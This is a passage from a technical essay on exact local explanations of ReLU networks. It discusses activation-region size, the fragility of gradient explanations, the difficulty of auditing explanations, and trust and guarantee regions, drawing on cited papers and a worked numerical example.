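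For one applicant in a credit dataset, LIME's fidelity was only 0.87 (1 is a perfect match) at the applicant's own data point, but it stayed above the 0.75 threshold farther from that point than SHAP's did. For another applicant, LIME's fidelity was below the threshold even at the applicant's own data point, and only SHAP's explanation had a usable range. The model was a set of decision trees, but the trade-off between accuracy at a point and accuracy around it also applies to ReLU networks.

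### Changes in a particular direction

The radius is the distance to the region's boundary in the least favourable direction, so a small radius alone does not establish premise 2. Under the model with independent gates, a digit often stays in its region after rounding errors but almost never after camera noise.

People also tend to ask about a particular change, such as paying off a debt before applying for a loan. Whether the formula answers such a question depends on how far the region extends in that direction. Lee and colleagues show that if the changed input has the same gating pattern as x, the formula is exact along the straight line between them, because the region is convex. A single forward pass is enough to check whether the patterns match.

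That pass also gives the network's output for the changed input, so the user no longer needs the formula to predict it. The formula still breaks down the effect of the change. Inside the region, the total effect is the sum of the effects of the individual features, and halving the change halves the effect.

Premise 2 therefore needs checking case by case for models with few inputs. For images, it is true of nearly every change a person would notice.

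### Breaking one output into parts

A more interesting reply rejects premise 3. A lender may only want to document how a network computed one applicant's score, without asking about anyone else's. The formula reproduces that score exactly, so the size of the region where it holds seems irrelevant.

But reproducing one output is far too easy, as the matrix (0.3, 0) showed in the worked example. Any coefficients A′ reproduce f(x) if the constant is f(x) − A′x. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) makes a similar point. It defines a local explanation as a region around x paired with a simple function meant to approximate the model there. If the region contains only x, a constant function can match the model exactly, but the paper calls such an explanation "obviously worthless" because it gives no insight beyond the output itself.

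Singling out one formula therefore requires something besides the output at x. This could be the network's behaviour near x or the computation it performed at x.

#### Choosing by the neighbourhood

Two affine functions that agree throughout a ball have the same coefficients, however small the ball is. A is therefore the only matrix that reproduces the network's output in a neighbourhood of x, whether that neighbourhood has a radius of 1 or 0.0000001.

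The drawback is that the parts of the output become statements about changes. In the worked example, x₂ gets a coefficient of 6 because a small change in x₂ changes the output by six times as much. A user who accepts this reason is still using the explanation to judge changes, though only changes inside the region. In a large image network, nearly all of these changes may be too small for an image file to store.

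The neighbourhood also has to be small for the formula to be exact. The best affine formula over a range that matters to the user would usually have different coefficients and some error. If the formula must be exact, the network's nearest boundary determines the size of the neighbourhood, and that boundary is unrelated to the user's question.

#### Choosing by the computation

The other answer is that A describes what the network did at x. Units with open gates passed on their pre-activations, units with closed gates passed on nothing, and A adds up the weights along the open paths. This description doesn't refer to other inputs, so the size of the region doesn't matter.

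The difficulty is that one can describe the same computation in more than one way. ReLU(z) equals z/2 + |z|/2. Suppose someone freezes |z| at its value for x, instead of freezing the gate. In the worked example at (1.0, 0.6), the frozen network then gives

f = 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 1.1

which also returns 0.3. Every step reproduces what the network computed, but x₁ now has an effect, and the coefficient of x₂ is a quarter of what it was.

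The obvious reason to freeze the gates rather than |z| is that the gates stay the same for a while as the input moves, while |z| changes immediately. But that reason relies on the neighbourhood again. Many people would agree that a gate is a more natural description of a ReLU than an absolute value, but the numbers computed at x fit both descriptions equally well. The computation at x shows which units were active and which weights took part, but it doesn't by itself determine how much each input mattered.

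#### What the parts mean

Even with A settled, the breakdown depends on where zero falls on each input's scale. On the original scale, x₂ contributes 6 × 0.6 = 3.6 and the constant is −3.3. Rescaling the inputs from the range 0 to 1 to the range −1 to 1 (digit experiments use both) changes x₂ to 0.2 and its coefficient to 3. Its contribution is then 0.6, a sixth of what it was, and the constant is −0.3, even though the network and the applicant are the same.

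Setting x₂ to zero lowers the output only from 0.3 to 0, because several gates switch on the way. The 3.6 therefore cannot be read as the amount that the output would lose without x₂, since the guarantee does not apply to such a distant input.

So the formula accounts for a single output correctly and repeatably, whatever the size of its region. The size matters when someone interprets a term as the effect of having or removing a feature.

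### Consistency when no two inputs share a region

OpenBox guarantees consistent explanations only for inputs in the same region. In the ordinary digit network, no two test images share a region, so the guarantee never applies to a pair of them. A method could give unrelated explanations to any two test images and still satisfy the guarantee.

The guarantee does cover near-copies of one image that fall in the same region. OpenBox also has no random element, so the same input always gets the same explanation. LIME fits its model to random samples, so it can give the same input different explanations. Heinrich, Krapf and Miethaner (2024) regard this as a significant problem in *EXPLORE*, whose main example is diagnosing fetal health. Repeatability is an advantage, but it doesn't help a doctor who expects two similar patients to get similar explanations.

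### Fragile explanations

Explanations can differ greatly between images that look the same. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, call an interpretation fragile if an imperceptible change to the image can substantially alter the interpretation without changing the predicted label. They worry about a doctor who uses an explanation to decide where to take a biopsy, when the explanation of a nearly identical scan would have highlighted a different place.

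They tested three methods on 512 correctly classified photographs from ImageNet. The simplest takes the absolute values of the class score's gradient and divides them by their sum. In a ReLU network, those absolute values are the sizes of the entries in one row of A, so this part of the experiment directly tests the coefficients of the exact formula.

Random noise alone greatly changed which pixels ranked as most important. When Ghorbani and colleagues moved every pixel value up or down by 8 grey levels at random, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels stayed in the top 1,000 on average, for all three methods. Chance would give an overlap of about 2%, so the explanations before and after the noise were still related. The importance maps also kept their overall shape, and the noise mainly changed local patches.

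Deliberate changes disrupted the explanations more. Ghorbani and colleagues searched for changes that lowered the importance of the top pixels, shifted the map's centre, or drew importance towards a chosen area. In a photograph correctly classified as a trailer truck, they moved the focus of all three explanations to the cloud above the truck. The explanation's own gradient is zero inside every region, so they replaced each ReLU with a smooth approximation during the search. The altered images they found also changed the original network's explanations.

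Integrated gradients, which average the formula along a line, were the hardest to manipulate, though still vulnerable. This fits the idea that an average over many regions is more stable than the formula from a single region.

Making a prediction robust to small input changes doesn't necessarily make its explanation robust. For 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, Ghorbani and colleagues found that the direction that changes the explanation fastest was often close to perpendicular to the direction that changes the prediction fastest. Lee and colleagues also point out that a gradient can be both large and stable, in which case the explanation is reliable but the prediction is easy to change.

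*On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (2018) reports similar fragility. Adding Gaussian noise to a handwritten digit barely changed the predicted probability but changed the explanations considerably, most of all those from LIME and from a method that hides parts of the image. Both methods use a wider neighbourhood than the gradient does, so a wide neighbourhood doesn't guarantee stability either. *Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing* (2021) shows the same kind of fragility in text models, using an algorithm called ExplainFooler that makes small changes to the wording.

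According to Ghorbani and colleagues, the gradient correctly measures the network's sensitivity at both the original image and the altered one, and the two measurements differ because the network itself is sensitive to small changes. They therefore do not conclude that the explanation methods are broken. This is right, and it applies even more clearly to exact formulas, since each is provably correct in its own region. But it also means that neither formula is *the* reason both images got the same label.

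### Verdicts for other uses

The exact formula is meant for measuring sensitivity to tiny changes, and it gives the effect of any change smaller than the radius without error. But the user has to check that such changes are possible. A count of missed payments, for example, can change only by whole numbers, and the smallest step may already leave the region.

A small region undermines an exact local explanation when the explanation is used to predict the effect of a realistic change, unless the changed input has the same gating pattern. If the change is known in advance, running the network on the changed input takes less work and is more reliable than extrapolating from the formula. If the aim is to cover many possible changes at once, the formula needs a measured range and a stated error within that range.

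If two applicants have the same gating pattern, the difference in their scores is exactly A times the difference between their inputs. Otherwise, neither applicant's formula is enough. In the worked example, the output falls from 0.3 to 0 between (1.0, 0.6) and (1.0, 0.5). The first input's formula predicts a fall of 0.6, and the second's predicts no change. Averaging A along the line between them gives a coefficient of 3 for x₂, which accounts for the actual fall of 0.3. This is the integrated gradients method with one applicant as the baseline for the other, and Sotoudeh and Thakur's algorithm can compute the average exactly.

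Small regions are a serious obstacle for an outsider auditing a model whose explanations they don't trust. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg consider a company that might invent explanations to make its hiring decisions look fair. An auditor receives a random sample of applicants with their decisions and explanations, and tries to estimate how often an explanation disagrees too much with the model within its own region.

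An auditor can check whether a local explanation matches the model only by observing other applicants in the same region. If one applicant in a billion falls in that region, the auditor needs a sample of about a billion to expect to see one there. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that the amount of data needed grows as the regions shrink, and conclude that such auditing is practically impossible in typical high-dimensional settings. They add that passing this check is only a minimum requirement, because an explanation can match the model locally and still mislead.

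The obstacle is the auditor's limited access. An auditor with the network's weights can recompute A and expose an invented formula. An auditor who can choose the queries can also check every coefficient by changing one input at a time within the region. For the 18-layer image network discussed earlier, however, the region's estimated radius is about the size of the gap between neighbouring 32-bit numbers close to 1, so this check would require higher precision.

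Even an exact formula describes the model only within its activation region. At (1.0, 0.6), the coefficient of x₁ is zero, yet raising x₁ to 1.35 increases the output from 0.3 to 0.5. If x₁ were a protected characteristic, an auditor might wrongly conclude from the zero coefficient that the model ignores it. To show that a model does not use a feature, an auditor has to vary that feature over its whole realistic range.

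### Exact ranges for a ReLU network

When the weights are available, it is easy to state the exact range along with the formula. Starting at (1.0, 0.6), x₁ alone can vary between 0.60 and 1.25, or x₂ alone between 0.55 and 1.00, without switching a gate. Including these two intervals in the explanation would be enough to prevent the mistake about x₁.

The intervals do not hold jointly, because the point (0.6, 1.0) satisfies both but lies outside the region. A box, with one interval for each feature, can give a joint range. The largest box that lies in the region and contains the input (1.0, 0.6) lets x₁ vary from 0.90 to 1.25 and x₂ from 0.55 to 0.90. Its area is about twelve times that of the largest square centred on the input, which extends 0.05 in each direction.

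Each gate adds one linear condition on the box's worst corner, so finding this box is a convex optimisation problem that standard software can solve. In a large network, though, even the largest box would usually be too small to be useful, so other methods accept some error to cover a wider range.

### Trust regions

Dhurandhar and colleagues look for the largest cube centred on the input in which an explanation's fidelity stays above a threshold. For a model g and an explanation e, fidelity at a point is 1 − |g − e|. The method uses only the model's outputs, so it works for any model. It samples points in a cube, enlarges the cube if they all meet the threshold and shrinks it if one fails. In the experiments, it tried 10 cubes per explanation with at most 10,000 queries each, for a total of up to 100,000 queries.

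The guarantee is probabilistic. Suppose that a share p of the sampled points have a fidelity within ε of the lowest in the cube. With Q uniformly random queries, the chance that the search comes within ε of the true minimum is at least

1 − e^(−Qp)

If the explanation fails in one thousandth of a cube, 10,000 random queries have a more than 99.99% chance of finding a failure, but if it fails in only one millionth, the chance is 1%. Adversarial changes are so rare among random ones that a cube could pass the test and still contain them. Dhurandhar and colleagues offer an adaptive version that samples more heavily where fidelity looks low. On an artificial function with ten inputs, it returned a half-width of 0.142 with 10 queries per cube and the correct value, 0.1, with 10,000.

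The regions do have some practical value. In the credit data, an applicant's explanation shared on average 85% of its five most important features with the explanations of other applicants inside its trust region, compared with 77% outside. Reusing explanations within these regions saved about 80% of the queries that LIME would have needed.

A wide trust region is not always a sign of a good explanation, because the output may simply be flat. This is easiest to see in a bound that Dhurandhar and colleagues derive for models whose output changes by at most l per unit of distance. If a linear explanation with coefficients α matches the model at x, its error stays below θ within a distance of

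θ / (‖α‖ + l)

Computing the bound takes no queries but requires knowing l. In the worked example, the steepest slope anywhere is about 6.3, so for an error of 0.03 the bound guarantees a distance of 0.0024, a twentieth of the exact radius. If an explanation instead gave both inputs a coefficient of zero, ‖α‖ would be zero and the guaranteed distance would double to 0.0047. This useless explanation gets a larger distance because the output itself changes by no more than the allowed error over that distance. A tolerance should therefore be small compared with how much the output varies in the region.

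### Guarantee regions

In *Guarantee Regions for Local Explanations*, Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2024) use boxes instead of cubes, so the range can be wide for one feature and narrow for another. They require 99% confidence that a simple model agrees with the complex one, within a tolerance, on at least 99% of the box's volume.

The basic test draws random points from a box and rejects the box if any point fails. If less than 99% of the box were acceptable, 459 random points would all pass less than 1% of the time. Since the algorithm tests many boxes, it uses stricter tests that together keep the risk of a false guarantee below 1%. The algorithm first finds an interval for each feature alone, then gradually combines features and narrows the intervals.

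Havasi and colleagues prove that finding even approximately the largest box can take a number of model evaluations that grows exponentially with the number of features. The bound is on the order of 252 for 10 features, 155 million for 30, and more than 10²³⁴ for the 784 pixels of a digit. Their algorithm instead finds a large box that may not be the largest. On five small datasets with 4 to 30 features, it needed between 13,000 and 245,000 evaluations per explanation.

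They also tested whether the boxes reveal misleading explanations. For explanations that gave an important feature zero weight, they compared a model that ignored the feature with one that used it. The box was much shorter along that feature for the model that used it. A short interval is only a warning, because the algorithm can miss part of the true range, and in one case it returned a small box for an explanation that wasn't misleading. The statistical guarantee supports a long interval.

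The 1% allowance is less strict than it looks when there are many features. In a 30-dimensional box, a central box with sides 85% as long contains less than 1% of the volume, so the explanation could fail everywhere in that central box, where the explained input may lie, and still meet the guarantee. This is unlikely in practice, since the simple models were fitted around the input and the measured agreement was about 99.99%. The possibility is still a reason to test points close to the input separately.

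### Merged regions and decision boundaries

Sudjianto and colleagues simplify the network so that each formula holds over a wider range. They regard regions that contain a single training record, or records of a single class, as a critical problem in networks with many parameters. The formula for a region with only one record has little support in the data, even though it describes the network exactly. They merge connected regions that have similar coefficients, and absorb the tiny regions into neighbours with more records.

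Merging the formulas leaves a smaller set, each covering many cases. The merged formulas guarantee nothing about the original network, because they no longer match every output in their regions. If a lender used the simplified model for its decisions, the merged formulas would explain those decisions exactly, but the lender would have to accept any loss of accuracy. *Clustering-Based Interpretation of Deep ReLU Network* (2021) takes a related approach, using the network's own division of the dataset into clusters to report each feature's importance for a whole cluster.

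Heinrich and colleagues instead report how far the features can change before the predicted class does. Their method, EXPLORE, reconstructs all the decision boundaries in a chosen neighbourhood from linear pieces, and for ReLU networks the reconstruction is exact. For one case in the fetal health data, it showed that a small fall in the number of contractions would change the prediction to "pathological". An approximate method that modelled only the nearest boundary missed this. For 215 of 426 test cases, LIME captured the boundaries poorly, and its agreement with the network often fell below 60%.

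This answers a question that patients and loan applicants are likely to ask, and the answer can cover many activation regions. The network in this example had only five input features. A neighbourhood in a large image network can contain too many regions to list, so this kind of exact reconstruction is realistic only for small models or very small neighbourhoods.
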